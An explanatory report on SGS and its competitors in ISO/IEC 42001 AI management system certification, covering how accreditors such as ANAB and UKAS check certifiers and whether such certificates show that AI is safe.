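# SGS and the market for AI assurance: competitors, accreditation and the dispute over what certification shows

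## SGS and the other certifiers of AI management systems

SGS is a Swiss company that tests products, inspects goods and certifies organisations against published standards. It is based in Baar, employs more than 100,000 people and is listed on the Swiss stock exchange. Since 2023 SGS has also audited how organisations manage artificial intelligence (AI). It audits them against ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for AI management systems, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. An organisation that passes receives a certificate it can show to customers, investors and regulators.

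Many other firms sell the same certificate. The older ones are general certifiers like SGS: BSI in Britain, DNV in Norway, Bureau Veritas in France and the German TÜV companies. Newer competitors come from IT auditing and accountancy, above all the American firm Schellman. Since they all audit against the same standard, they distinguish themselves mainly by their accreditations, the clients they can name and their other AI services.

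### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

A management system is the set of policies, roles, procedures and reviews an organisation uses to pursue a stated aim. Companies have long sought certificates for their management of quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same structure to the responsible development, provision or use of AI.

The organisation first decides which activities, sites and AI systems the management system will cover. Senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff then identify the risks of the AI systems and decide how to treat them, and they separately assess how the systems could affect individuals, groups and society. The organisation then has to run these procedures, keep records, audit itself, report the results to management and correct what went wrong. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls on matters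 such as data quality, documentation, information for users and dealings with suppliers. The organisation writes a statement of applicability, which records which of these controls it applies or leaves out, and why.

Much therefore depends on the organisation's own choices. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American accreditation body, explains in *ISO/IEC 42001* that the design of the system varies with the organisation's size, its objectives and its role as a producer, developer or user of AI. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, would have to consider unfair rejection as a risk, choose measures against it, put someone in charge and keep evidence that the measures work. But the standard contains no maximum error rate and no pass mark for a bias test. The company sets its own criteria, and the auditors check whether these meet the standard's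 requirements and whether staff follow them.

### The audit cycle, and how certification differs from testing and accreditation

The first certification audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors read the documents, check the proposed scope and judge whether the organisation is ready. In stage 2 they interview staff and sample records to find out whether people follow the written procedures. The auditors record any failure to meet a requirement as a nonconformity. The organisation must correct major nonconformities before the certifier will issue a certificate, but for minor ones it needs only an acceptable plan to correct them. Someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision on certification.

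The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit and carry out a recertification audit before the certificate expires.

Unlike certifying a management system, testing an AI system means feeding inputs to a particular model and measuring, for example, the accuracy of its outputs or its resistance to malicious prompts. The result applies to that version of the model under the conditions tested. A certification auditor may ask to see such results but does not have to produce any. SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) makes the same distinction between ISO/IEC 42001, which contains the requirements for governance, and the newer 42119 series, which is meant as the technical basis for testing. The overview of the 42119 series came out in 2025, but the part on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses,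 was still under development in January 2026.

An accreditation body, usually one per country, assesses whether a certification body has the competence, impartiality and processes to certify against a specific standard. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) explains accreditation to customers in roughly these terms. Accreditation for information security does not cover AI management, which requires a further accreditation. A firm can still issue AI management certificates without it, as several of the firms below, including SGS, did at first.

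### SGS's certificates and accreditations

In October 2023, before ISO/IEC 42001 was published, SGS presented its first certificate for an AI management system to AI Clearing, whose software monitors the progress of construction projects (SGS, 2023). The auditors worked from the final draft of the standard. ANAB could not have accredited SGS for that work, because it launched its programme for the standard only in January 2024, according to its parent organisation, ANSI.

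SGS certified OrionStar Robotics, a Chinese company, in July 2024. SGS's *OrionStar Robotics Achieves China’s First AI Management Certification* (2024) describes the certificate as the first in China and SGS's first in Asia.

SGS later gained accreditation in Singapore. The Singapore Accreditation Council opened its programme with effect from 17 February 2025, according to its *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025). Four days later, SGS announced a certificate for Changi Airport Group under the council's accreditation. SGS was therefore probably accredited that week, though the council had presumably begun its assessment earlier, since four days is too short for an ordinary application. SGS's *Confirming Changi Airport’s Dedication to Safe and Secure AI* (2025) calls this SGS's "first-ever accredited" certificate, so the certificates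 for AI Clearing and OrionStar were unaccredited when SGS issued them.

The scope of the Changi certificate is limited to five applications: a forecast of the revenue each customer will bring, a product recommender, a prediction of who is likely to buy or take certain actions, a search function with generative AI, and an estimate of the number of transferring passengers. Three are about selling things, and none is about baggage screening, border control or the movement of aircraft. A traveller who sees SGS's headline about an airport's "safe and secure AI" could easily assume that the certificate covers those functions.

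SGS next gained accreditation from ANAB, which it announced on 29 April 2025. In SGS's *New ANSI ANAB Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001* (2025), Aymeric Riverieulx, who leads the relevant business, said SGS wanted the accreditation so that clients could combine the AI audit with audits for quality, environmental management and information security, which SGS already carried out under ANAB's accreditation. SGS's current service page, *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, advertises both the ANAB and Singapore accreditations.

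SGS also certified KPMG in India, part of the international accounting and consulting network. This certificate also covers only part of the organisation. It applies to the offices in Gurugram and Noida, according to SGS's *KPMG in India receives ISO 42001 Certification for Artificial Intelligence Management*, while KPMG lists offices in 19 Indian cities. A smaller client, the Singapore technology company Cedars Digital (2026), announced in June 2026 that SGS had certified it and that Deloitte had advised it on how to prepare.

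### The services around the certificate

SGS offers help at nearly every step before the audit. It sells courses on the standard and a gap assessment, in which its staff identify the requirements a client's system doesn't yet meet. In October 2025 it added AI Trust Check, an online questionnaire on AI governance, data management, risk control and supplier accountability. Users instantly receive a report that compares their answers with ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, and recommends improvements. SGS (2025) suggests using the results to prepare for its own assurance and certification services, so the tool is partly a way of finding customers. Outsiders can't treat a good score as evidence, because the organisation answers the questions about itself.

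SGS's testing services examine AI systems more directly than its management certification does. They include tests of data quality, robustness, fairness and explainability. SGS also offers adversarial testing, red teaming, and technical tests of chatbots and other generative systems. In December 2025 SGS (2025) announced another certificate for AI Clearing, which also covers management. SGS called it the world's first under ISO/IEC 5259-3, a standard for managing the quality of data used in AI.

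SGS also lists "advisory" among its AI services, offering guidance on risk management and on preparing for standards and regulation. The general rules for certifiers forbid them from consulting on management systems, so the line between permitted guidance and consultancy matters for any firm that offers both certification and advice.

In July 2026 SGS and CertX, a specialist certifier for AI, cybersecurity and functional safety, presented a joint system for using AI in audits. The system turns standards and regulations into machine-readable requirements. AI then matches a client's documents to these requirements and flags gaps, inconsistencies and missing evidence, while human experts make the final decision. SGS (2026) reports "substantial reductions in processing time" in controlled scenarios, but gives no numbers and does not say how often the system misses a gap that a human auditor would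 catch. The announcement describes the relationship as a collaboration and does not mention SGS buying CertX.

### How much of SGS's business is AI

SGS places its AI work in a business called Digital Trust, which is one of the two pillars of its growth plan, Strategy 27, along with sustainability. In the first half of 2026, the whole group had sales of 3,683 million Swiss francs, up 7.6% on a year earlier, or 5.6% organically. SGS (2026) reported an adjusted operating margin of 15.1%, and its chief executive, Géraldine Picaud, said that Digital Trust and Sustainability had led the faster growth in the second quarter. Digital Trust grew by 38% and Sustainability by 18%, according to *SGS (SGSN) H1 2026 earnings summary* (2026) by Quartr, a financial information service.

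The 38% growth is for all of Digital Trust, which includes AI certification but also the security of connected products, digital services and infrastructure, and other work that has little to do with AI. SGS's results announcement includes no sales figure for AI, so AI certification could account for a large part of the growth or almost none of it.

### The general certifiers compared

BSI is SGS's closest rival in this field and has more accreditations. On 9 December 2024 BSI (2024) announced accreditation by the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA), the Dutch accreditor. It had certified its first client, KPMG Australia, a month earlier, so BSI too had issued a certificate before it announced any accreditation. On 17 November 2025 BSI (2025) announced accreditation by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). UKAS also reported this on its site, quoting BSI's statement that it was the first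 certifier UKAS had accredited for the standard. On 10 March 2026 BSI (2026) added accreditation by ANAB and became, by its own account, the first certifier with all three.

In the same announcement BSI cited its research finding that 26% of organisations were taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001. That figure measures interest in the standard rather than certification. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* describes a testing service for companies that have adapted a language model to their own use. BSI checks the model's outputs against defined, measurable criteria in realistic use cases.

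DNV also holds accreditation from the RvA. Its first client with an accredited certificate was Cognizant, a large IT services company. DNV describes itself as one of the first certifiers to gain accreditation, but its announcement has no date to check this against.

Bureau Veritas's accreditation is the best documented in public, because the accreditor published the decision. At its meeting of 13 July 2026, a committee of Accredia, the Italian accreditor, extended the accreditation of Bureau Veritas's Italian branch to ISO/IEC 42001. Accredia's *Delibera del Comitato Settoriale di Accreditamento Certificazione e Ispezione* (2026) records the same extension for two Italian certifiers, Certiquality and RINA. It also lists new accreditations for SGS's Italian company, covering food safety and environmental declarations about vehicles, but none for AI at that meeting. An accreditor grants accreditation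 to a particular legal entity for particular standards, and belonging to a worldwide group does not widen it.

Bureau Veritas also has a joint offering with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, to help large and mid-sized European companies manage AI risks and deal with regulation. Bureau Veritas planned to introduce the offering from the second quarter of 2026.

The TÜV companies share a name and a history in German technical inspection, but they are separate, competing groups. TÜV Rheinland (2026) reports that ISMS-AC, a Japanese accreditor, accredited its Japanese subsidiary from 14 January 2026, the first accreditation in Japan for this standard. Siemens' *ISO 42001*, a page on the company's website, offers advisory and certification services "powered by TÜV SÜD" but does not name an accreditor. TÜV UK, which UKAS has accredited, belongs to a third group, TÜV NORD, so its accreditation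 does not show whether TÜV SÜD or TÜV Rheinland is accredited.

In the table, a dash stands where there is no confirmed entry. It does not mean that the firm lacks the accreditation or service.

| Firm | Accreditor for ISO/IEC 42001 | Date | AI testing services | Notable clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGS | Singapore Accreditation Council; ANAB (US) | February 2025; announced 29 April 2025 | Data quality, robustness, fairness, explainability, adversarial tests, red teaming | AI Clearing, OrionStar Robotics, Changi Airport Group, KPMG in India |
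| BSI | RvA (Netherlands); UKAS (UK); ANAB (US) | Announced 9 December 2024; 17 November 2025; 10 March 2026 | Performance tests of adapted large language models | KPMG Australia |
| TÜV SÜD | — | — | — | — |
| TÜV Rheinland | ISMS-AC (Japan), for the Japanese subsidiary | 14 January 2026 | — | — |
| DNV | RvA (Netherlands) | — | — | Cognizant |
| Bureau Veritas | Accredia (Italy), for the Italian branch | 13 July 2026 | — | — |

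The field also includes two German certifiers besides these six. DEKRA (2025), best known for vehicle inspection, announced accreditation by ANAB in November 2025, and DQS (2026) followed in February 2026.

### The specialist IT auditors

Software and cloud companies often buy their security audits from specialist firms. One of these, Schellman, is an accounting firm that assesses cloud services for the American government's FedRAMP programme and payment systems for the card industry, and certifies organisations against ISO standards. On 24 September 2024 Schellman (2024) announced that it was the first certifier ANAB had accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. SGS and BSI announced their accreditation later, although SGS had certified AI Clearing before Schellman issued any certificate under the standard.

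Schellman also has the most prominent clients among AI developers and cloud providers. AWS announced an accredited certificate for several of its AI services in late 2024, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced one for its AI management system in January 2025. Both named Schellman as the certifier. Evisort, whose AI platform serves legal professionals, was another early client. In an announcement by TrustCloud, whose compliance software Evisort had used to prepare, Evisort said it was among the first companies worldwide with an accredited certificate.

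Unlike its competitor Schellman, A-LIGN issued its first certificate before it had ANAB's accreditation. The certificate went to the AI video company Synthesia. After gaining accreditation, A-LIGN announced that Synthesia and its other certified customers would now have accredited certification. A buyer who looks only at the date on such a certificate can therefore misjudge when the certifier was accredited. The accounting firms Sensiba and Armanino have since gained ANAB's accreditation as well.

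For these firms, the AI certificate extends an existing relationship. A cloud company that already has its information security audited every year can add ISO/IEC 42001 without looking for a new auditor, and much of the paperwork overlaps. This is probably a better explanation than any difference in AI expertise for why the large technology companies in the list went to Schellman and an airport went to SGS.

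### Who was first

In January 2026 SGS described itself as "First to deliver accredited AI management system certification" and also as first with end-to-end services for complying with the EU's AI Act. The first claim is doubtful, because Schellman announced its accreditation almost five months before SGS's certificate for Changi Airport, and BSI announced its own more than two months before the certificate.

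AWS and Anthropic announced accredited certificates from Schellman before SGS announced its first, on 21 February 2025. SGS therefore cannot support its claim by distinguishing between gaining accreditation and issuing an accredited certificate, even though a competitor might have held accreditation for months before using it. SGS's certificate for AI Clearing is earlier than all the others discussed here, but it does not support the claim either, because SGS issued it against a draft and without accreditation. SGS may have meant that it was the first to offer accredited certification and AI Act services together, though few readers would take the sentence that way, and "end-to-end" is too vague to test.

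Most of the rival claims are easier to defend because the firms worded them more narrowly. Schellman was first with ANAB, BSI was first with UKAS, and TÜV Rheinland's subsidiary was first in Japan. SGS also worded a claim narrowly in 2025, when it called Changi's certificate the world's first for airport customer services. These claims can all be true at once, and they give a customer little help in choosing a certifier. Checking whether the legal entity that will sign the certificate has a current accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, and which body granted it, is more useful.

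## What accreditation by ANAB, UKAS and their counterparts checks

Before an accreditation body accredits a certifier, its assessors examine how the certifier works and watch it carry out an audit. They don't repeat the certifier's audits or test its clients' AI systems.

The assessors apply two international standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the general rules for every certifier of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for those that certify AI management systems.

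### From application to accreditation

ANAB treats each additional standard as a new application, according to its *Management Systems Accreditation Manual* (2021). SGS therefore had to go through another initial assessment for AI, although ANAB had already accredited it for other standards.

ANAB announces the application on its website and gives the public 30 days to comment. An assessor then compares the certifier's written procedures with the requirements. The Indian accreditor, the National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB), publishes its form for this step, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*. The certifier notes next to each clause of the two standards where its own documents meet the requirement. NABCB's assessors then mark the clause yes or no and add comments.

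ANAB next assesses the certifier's office, which it can also do remotely. By then the certifier needs at least one complete client file, from the application to the certification decision and a draft certificate. It must also have audited itself, and its managers must have reviewed the results. A certifier therefore has to find and audit a client before it can be accredited, which partly explains why SGS, BSI and A-LIGN all had clients for the new standard so early.

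ANAB then sends assessors to watch a real audit, both stage 1 and stage 2, with one assessor for each auditor. They judge the auditors' work but may not advise them. A client can refuse to let ANAB watch, but the certifier must then remove ANAB's symbol from the client's certificate or withdraw the certificate. If the client switches to another certifier to avoid being watched, the new certifier is not allowed to give it an ANAB-accredited certificate either.

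The certifier has to resolve every nonconformity the assessors found before ANAB's staff prepare the case for a decision by a subcommittee of its accreditation committee. Accreditation lasts up to five years, during which ANAB normally assesses the office and witnesses audits every year. ANAB can monitor a certifier more closely if, for example, complaints accumulate, the number of certifications rises or a conflict of interest appears. If ANAB suspends an accreditation, it publishes the suspension, and the certifier may not issue new accredited certificates for the standard concerned. JASANZ's *Exploring Accreditation Standards* describes much the same sequence of document review, office assessment and witnessed audits for Australia and New Zealand.

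ANAB also has a rule for certificates that a certifier issued before its accreditation, like the one A-LIGN gave Synthesia. Clients whose audits ANAB witnessed can receive an accredited certificate straight away. Other clients must first pass a surveillance or recertification audit held after the accreditation date. The certifier may not date the new certificate earlier than its accreditation. ANAB can make an exception for certifiers that another recognised accreditor had already accredited for the standard.

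### Recognition across borders

Assessors from the accreditation community evaluate the accreditation bodies themselves against the standard ISO/IEC 17011. Bodies that pass can join an arrangement under which they recognise each other's accreditations. Until the end of 2025, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran this arrangement for certifiers, and a sister organisation, ILAC, ran one for laboratories. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over from both on 1 January 2026. It is a non-profit society registered in New Zealand, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026).

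Accreditations under the old arrangements remain valid, and certifiers can still use the IAF mark. ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* gives 1 January 2029 as the expected end date for the mark's use, so seeing it on a certificate from 2027 would be no reason for suspicion.

UKAS sums up the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". A certified company therefore shouldn't need a second audit when it sells abroad. The principle helps certifiers less, since ANAB makes those with a recognised foreign accreditation complete its full application process. It may, however, accept some of the other accreditor's assessments in place of its own. BSI nevertheless obtained accreditation in the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, presumably because customers in each market trust the accreditor they know.

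Recognition also depends on the standard. ANAB's scope document for a certifier gives, where applicable, the date from which the certifier may use the international mark for each standard. A foreign buyer should look for the date under ISO/IEC 42001, because a date under ISO 9001 doesn't apply to it.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of auditors

ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, about 19 months after the standard for AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 costs 159 Swiss francs, but anyone can read its clauses in NABCB's form.

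Each auditor needs a university-level education or its equivalent and at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection. At least one year of experience must relate to AI systems. The auditor must also have completed at least 24 hours of training that covers auditing AI management systems. Within the last five years, the auditor must have spent at least ten days auditing management systems of any kind, or taken part in at least three full audits of them.

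A data protection officer could meet the requirement for work experience after only a year on an AI project, without ever having trained a model. The standard partly makes up for this by requiring the team as a whole to understand machine learning, software development and the client's technical field, such as image recognition or fraud detection. The team must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed. The certifier can add technical experts, but an auditor must accompany them and they may not act as auditors.

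The rules for team leaders are stricter. A leader must have gained experience in audits supervised by someone who has already conducted at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Hardly anyone could have met this condition when the standard was new, so ISO/IEC 42006 allows participation in three information security audits to count instead of three AI audits for up to two years after its year of publication. ISO/IEC 42006 came out in 2025, so the exception can last until the end of 2027. Until then, a person can lead an AI audit without having taken part in one before, if they meet the other requirements. A buyer can ask the certifier how many AI audits the team leader has done.

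### Independence, access and scope

A general rule bans certifiers, and any company they control, from consultancy. ISO/IEC 42006 spells out what this means for clients seeking an AI certificate. The certifier may not advise them on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, recommend specific solutions for their AI systems, or carry out their internal audits, even if it calls the audits "inspections" or "assessments". It may teach public courses with generic content and check before the certification audit whether a client is ready.

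SGS's gap assessments can comply with these rules if staff only establish whether the client is ready for an audit at the proposed scope, but not if they also tell the client how to close the gaps. It is harder to tell whether the AI Trust Check questionnaire complies, because it is generic and automated but recommends improvements to the individual organisation.

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, allows them to outsource audits to another firm unless that firm is a management system consultancy. ISO/IEC 42006 bans outsourcing audits for AI certification. Certifiers may still hire individual freelance auditors, since ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not count this as outsourcing.

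Auditors have no automatic right to see source code or training data. Before the audit, the certifier asks the client whether any relevant material, such as source code, raw data or records of how controls work, is too confidential to show. The certifier decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without this material. If it can't, the audit may not go ahead until the client arranges access. The rule prevents a client from quietly withholding something essential, but the certifier, which is paid by the client, judges what is essential.

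The certifier must also ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the statement of applicability reflects this. A company seeking certification for its hiring software could not leave out its process for handling complaints about unfair rejection, if that process is significant. But the rule doesn't seem to require a company to include all its AI systems. AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, from a group that works with UKAS, confirms that the certified "organisation" can be a single department. Changi Airport's certificate for five applications is thus compatible with the rule. If a covered system depends on services outside the scope, such as a shared database, the company must include the connection in its risk assessment.

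Every certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. It must also state that it does not authorise labelling of products, processes or services, so a software company may not put an "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" badge on its chatbot. The company may advertise that it has a certified management system, as long as it doesn't imply that the certifier approved the product. Certifiers' advertising must also be accurate and not misleading, and SGS's headline about Changi's "safe and secure AI" comes close to breaching that requirement.

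### How long an audit takes

ISO/IEC 42006 contains a binding annex for calculating the length of an audit. The calculation starts from the number of people involved in the AI processes and the organisation's role, such as developer or user. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a page by an accounting firm that issues these certificates, gives figures that it attributes to the standard.

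A company that sells software for ranking job applicants might have 32 employees who work on the software full time and six who spend half their time on it. Those six count as three full-time posts, and contractors' hours add another three, for a total of 38. This falls in the band from 26 to 45 people in Sensiba's table. The company would need 6 auditor days if it were a developer or provider of AI, 8.5 if it were a "producer" responsible for the whole cycle from design to deployment, and 11.5 if it had several roles.

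With 6 auditor days, two auditors would have three days each. That time must also cover writing the report and consulting within the team, so each auditor has less than three days to read documents, interview staff and sample records. If the auditors find nonconformities, the certifier must schedule extra time to evaluate the corrections.

These figures are a starting point. ISO's final draft (2025) of the standard has a section on factors for adjusting the time and separate sections on surveillance and recertification audits. The starting point depends on the size of the workforce, not how many people the AI affects, so by Sensiba's figures a provider with ten staff starts at 3.5 days whether its software ranks a thousand applicants a year or ten million.

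### Four accreditors' routes to the new standard

ANAB opened its programme in January 2024, a month after ISO/IEC 42001 was published, and reported 15 applications before it had accredited anyone. It accredited Schellman that September, ten months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so it could not apply the final rules for auditors' experience, source code and scope to its early accreditations. ANAB's requirements now include the final standard and a rule of its own. A certifier accredited in 2024 therefore met different criteria from one accredited in 2026, although ANAB's yearly assessments should since have brought the earlier certifiers up to the current criteria.

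UKAS ran a longer pilot, with a technical advisory committee and outside AI specialists. In September 2025 it reported that seven certifiers were nearing completion (Alcumus ISOQAR, BSI, Intertek, LRQA, NQA, Schellman and TÜV UK) and another 12 organisations were in a second group. UKAS assessors were witnessing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. UKAS granted its first accreditation to BSI in November 2025, four months after ISO/IEC 42006 came out and almost 14 months after Schellman announced the first from ANAB. UKAS has since ended the pilot, and its ordinary operations team now handles applications, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*.

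The Standards Council of Canada (SCC) started its pilot before ISO/IEC 42001 was final. Sartoretto's *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* describes two parallel tracks. In one, assessors tried out audits of organisations against the draft standard. In the other, they reviewed individual AI products under product certification rules to find out how management system controls relate to evidence about the product. SCC then accredited its first certifier, MHM Advisory, under the draft of ISO/IEC 42006 and later began moving that accreditation to the final text.

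SCC concluded from the pilot that ISO/IEC 42001 is deliberately general and that higher-risk uses need additional sector-specific schemes, with criteria auditors can test and rules for sampling. Such schemes already exist for food safety and timber tracking.

NABCB decided not to specify sectors for accreditation, according to its *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026). A certifier accredited in India for AI management systems can therefore take on both a hospital and an online shop without a separate accreditation for healthcare. It must still put together an audit team that knows the client's business, but the certifier judges this for each audit, and NABCB can check only some of those judgements.

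### What accreditation leaves open

All accreditors rely on samples. ANAB's manual provides for witnessed audits each year for every standard, unless a more specific rule applies, but it doesn't require ANAB's assessors to attend a fixed share of a certifier's audits. ANAB schedules assessments about 120 days ahead, so the certifier has time to prepare and may perform better than usual. The certifier's auditors also check only some of the client's records, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a disclaimer about this in every audit report. An accredited certificate can therefore cover an AI system that neither the auditors nor the accreditor examined closely.

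Certifiers can also sell certificates without any accreditation. José Costa of MHM Advisory warned about cheap offers of unaccredited certificates, since nobody independent has checked the certifier's competence or impartiality. In November 2025, BSI warned of a "wild west" of unchecked or unaccredited providers. Both had a commercial interest in the warning. Costa's firm had just become the first in Canada with SCC's accreditation, and BSI gave its warning while announcing its own accreditation by UKAS. BSI did not say how many unaccredited certificates there were or give an example of a bad one. It had issued a certificate before it announced any accreditation.

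The warning is still reasonable, because a buyer has few other ways to tell a careful unaccredited audit from a superficial one. But a certificate may lack an accreditation symbol only because the certifier issued it early, as with SGS's first certificates.

False claims of accreditation are a more serious problem. UKAS's *Counterfeit certificates* reports several counterfeits in circulation and organisations that falsely claimed UKAS accreditation. The American accreditor IAS keeps a public list, *False Claims of Accreditation*. An entry from November 2025 concerns a Saudi certifier that issued a food safety certificate with the IAS and IAF symbols although it had no accreditation for that scope. The same could happen with AI certificates if a certifier accredited for information security but not for AI used the symbol on both.

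### How to check a certificate

A buyer can first check that the certificate names the certified organisation, its sites, the standard, the scope, the expiry date and the legal entity that issued it. An accredited certificate also carries the accreditor's symbol. The buyer can then look up the issuer in the accreditor's own directory to confirm that its accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001 and began before the certificate's issue date. ANAB has a searchable directory, and UKAS lists accredited bodies by category. Finding the accreditor's site independently is safer than following a link from the seller. The buyer can also check that the accreditor belongs to the international arrangement, since names can be misleading. For example, ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17021-1* page carries a notice that ANAB has no connection with an organisation called AQAI.

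This confirms the certifier's status but not that the certificate is genuine. UKAS runs a register for verifying certificates, CertCheck, and IAF created an international one, CertSearch. Neither is a complete check. *Warning*, from the German accreditor DAkkS, reports that fraudsters built an almost indistinguishable copy of CertSearch. DAkkS also regards use of CertSearch as voluntary, so a genuine certificate may be missing from it.

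The surest way for a buyer to check a certificate is to ask the certifier, using contact details from the accreditor's directory. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certifier to tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, except in special cases such as security. The buyer can then ask the certified company for the version of the statement of applicability named on the certificate. The company may refuse, but without that document the buyer can't see which of the 38 controls it left out.

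## Three views of what a certificate is worth

A buyer who has confirmed that a certificate is genuine still has to decide what it shows. Certifiers and accreditors present it as meaningful evidence of how an organisation handles the risks of its AI. The Canadian accreditor SCC and some researchers regard it as a starting point that needs to be supplemented with tests and sector rules. Researchers who study the developers of the most capable models want auditors to examine the models themselves and the decisions to release them.

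### Certification as meaningful assurance

The argument for certification starts from how quickly AI systems change. A company that sells hiring software may retrain its model in March, switch to another supplier's language model in June and add a new data source in the autumn. A test from February would then no longer describe the product in use. An outsider might learn more by checking whether the company notices such changes, reassesses the risks and acts on the results. ANAB describes the standard as a bridge between rapidly evolving technology and ethical oversight. In Sartoretto's account, SCC argues more concretely that the standard supports consistent results over time because it covers the AI an organisation builds, buys or uses, rather than a single tool.

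Researchers who do not sell certification have made a similar case. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) recommended that certification programmes emphasise governance criteria of lasting value, such as ethics training for developers, and adjust their technical criteria as the technology changes.

They also make the economic argument that certification helps because buyers of AI know much less about it than sellers do. Some properties, such as bias in a hiring tool, show up only over many cases, which a single customer may never collect. Customers cannot see others at all, such as how thoroughly the developer tested the tool before release. A certifier can look inside the company on behalf of all the buyers at once, and a careful company gets credit for work that customers could not otherwise see.

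Cost matters here too. In the theory of signalling, which the economist Michael Spence introduced in 1973, a credential is informative if it costs good candidates less than bad ones. Suppose a certificate brings in extra business worth B. Only careful companies will seek it if

cost to a careful company < B < cost to a careless company.

Suppose a certificate is worth €100,000 to a company (B). A careful company already tests its software and records its risks, so the audit and the remaining paperwork cost it €60,000. A careless company would have to start doing these things first, which would bring its total to €150,000, so it doesn't seek certification. Buyers can then infer care from the certificate. But if the careless company can buy template documents and pass for €70,000, both companies get certified and buyers can no longer use the certificate to tell them apart. A high price alone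 is therefore not evidence of care, because the certificate is informative only if passing the audit without being careful costs more than B.

Cihon and colleagues call this failure "symbol-substance decoupling", meaning that the organisation has the certificate without the practices. Their remedies include repeated assessments by independent assessors who gather their own evidence, and serious consequences for failing. ISO/IEC 42001 certification partly provides the first remedy, since it has yearly audits with interviews and samples of records. But the consequences of failing are fairly mild, because a company with major nonconformities can correct them and still get its certificate, and its customers will normally never hear about the first result.

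The other failure they describe is "means-ends decoupling", in which an organisation actually meets the criteria but the criteria don't achieve the programme's purpose. Better auditing can't fix this problem, which is the main objection to treating the certificate as evidence of safety, because the certificate's criteria concern management and the buyer cares about what the AI does. Defenders can reply that organisations that look for risks should find more of them, and that no certificate in any field guarantees results.

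Some certifiers promise more than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can support. SGS tells customers that certification enables them to "implement AI safely" and ensure that "all relevant safeguards are in place". In 2023 SGS wrote that AI Clearing's certificate meant the company could implement AI "more safely and efficiently". DEKRA's *New Certification Provides Independent Proof of Responsible AI Governance* (2025) offers to help customers demonstrate "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI from design through deployment". Yet ANAB, which accredits both firms, says that the standard "does not certify products or services". Bureau Veritas makes a more limited claim, that certification "signals" proactive management of AI risks.

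SGS's first phrase is compatible with ANAB's statement, since a better-run organisation may well use AI more safely even though nobody has certified its products. The phrase "all relevant safeguards" is harder to defend, because the organisation decides which safeguards are relevant and the auditors see only a sample of the evidence that they work. The auditors can report something useful but much more limited, which is that the organisation compared its safeguards with the standard's list of controls, justified what it left out and, in the sampled cases, did what it had planned.

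### Certification as a base for testing and sector rules

Sartoretto says SCC wants sector schemes for higher-risk uses partly because auditors' interpretations of the standard diverge without testable criteria. One auditor might accept a yearly bias test of hiring software while another insists on a test after every update, and both could defend their reading of the general text. The ISO/IEC 42119 series is meant to supply methods for the tests themselves. SGS already sells such tests separately from its certificates.

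In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) tried to identify what an audit against the standard does not show about machines that act in the physical world, such as robots and driverless cars. They divided the standard's requirements into 159 questions. For each one, an assessor first records the usual verdict: conformity, an opportunity for improvement, or a minor or major nonconformity. The assessor then records where in the system the practice or fault lies (such as perception, decision-making, human supervision or the company's governance) and scores the practice from 0 to 4 on five aspects, including monitoring and improvement. Fixed rules turn these entries into a maturity level, a target that rises with the possible harm, and a recommended action.

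They applied the method to an accident in San Francisco in October 2023, when another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then carried out a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while she was still underneath. The car had lost track of her, its control software triggered the wrong response, and the remote staff could not intervene in time. Investigators later found that Cruise had reported the incident incompletely.

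Surve and colleagues found enough evidence in the public record to answer 51 of the 159 questions, and recorded 50 nonconformities and one conformity. Question 87, on communication, and question 113, on control of operations, both received a major nonconformity, but for different problems. The first concerned what Cruise told others about the accident, and the second concerned software that moved a car with a person beneath it. Cruise would have needed checks on disclosure to fix the communication problem, but engineers to validate the control logic and make the car stay where it was to fix the software. A list of nonconformities by clause does not show this difference, although a good auditor's notes might.

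A finding of conformity can leave out even more. Suppose Cruise had written a procedure for what its cars do after a collision, assigned someone to it and reviewed it every year. An auditor could have found all of this in order even if no one had tested the manoeuvre with a body under the car. To find that fault, an engineer has to think of the scenario and test it, which is why Surve and colleagues recommend testing perception on a wider range of scenarios.

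The case can't show that certification would have failed to prevent the accident, because ISO/IEC 42001 came out two months later and Cruise serves only as an example. Accident reports concentrate on what went wrong, so 50 nonconformities out of 51 is about what one would expect and is weak evidence about the rest of the company. Surve and colleagues acknowledge this bias in the record, and that nobody checked whether other assessors would give the same scores. Their method helps an organisation decide where to test, but doesn't test the car itself.

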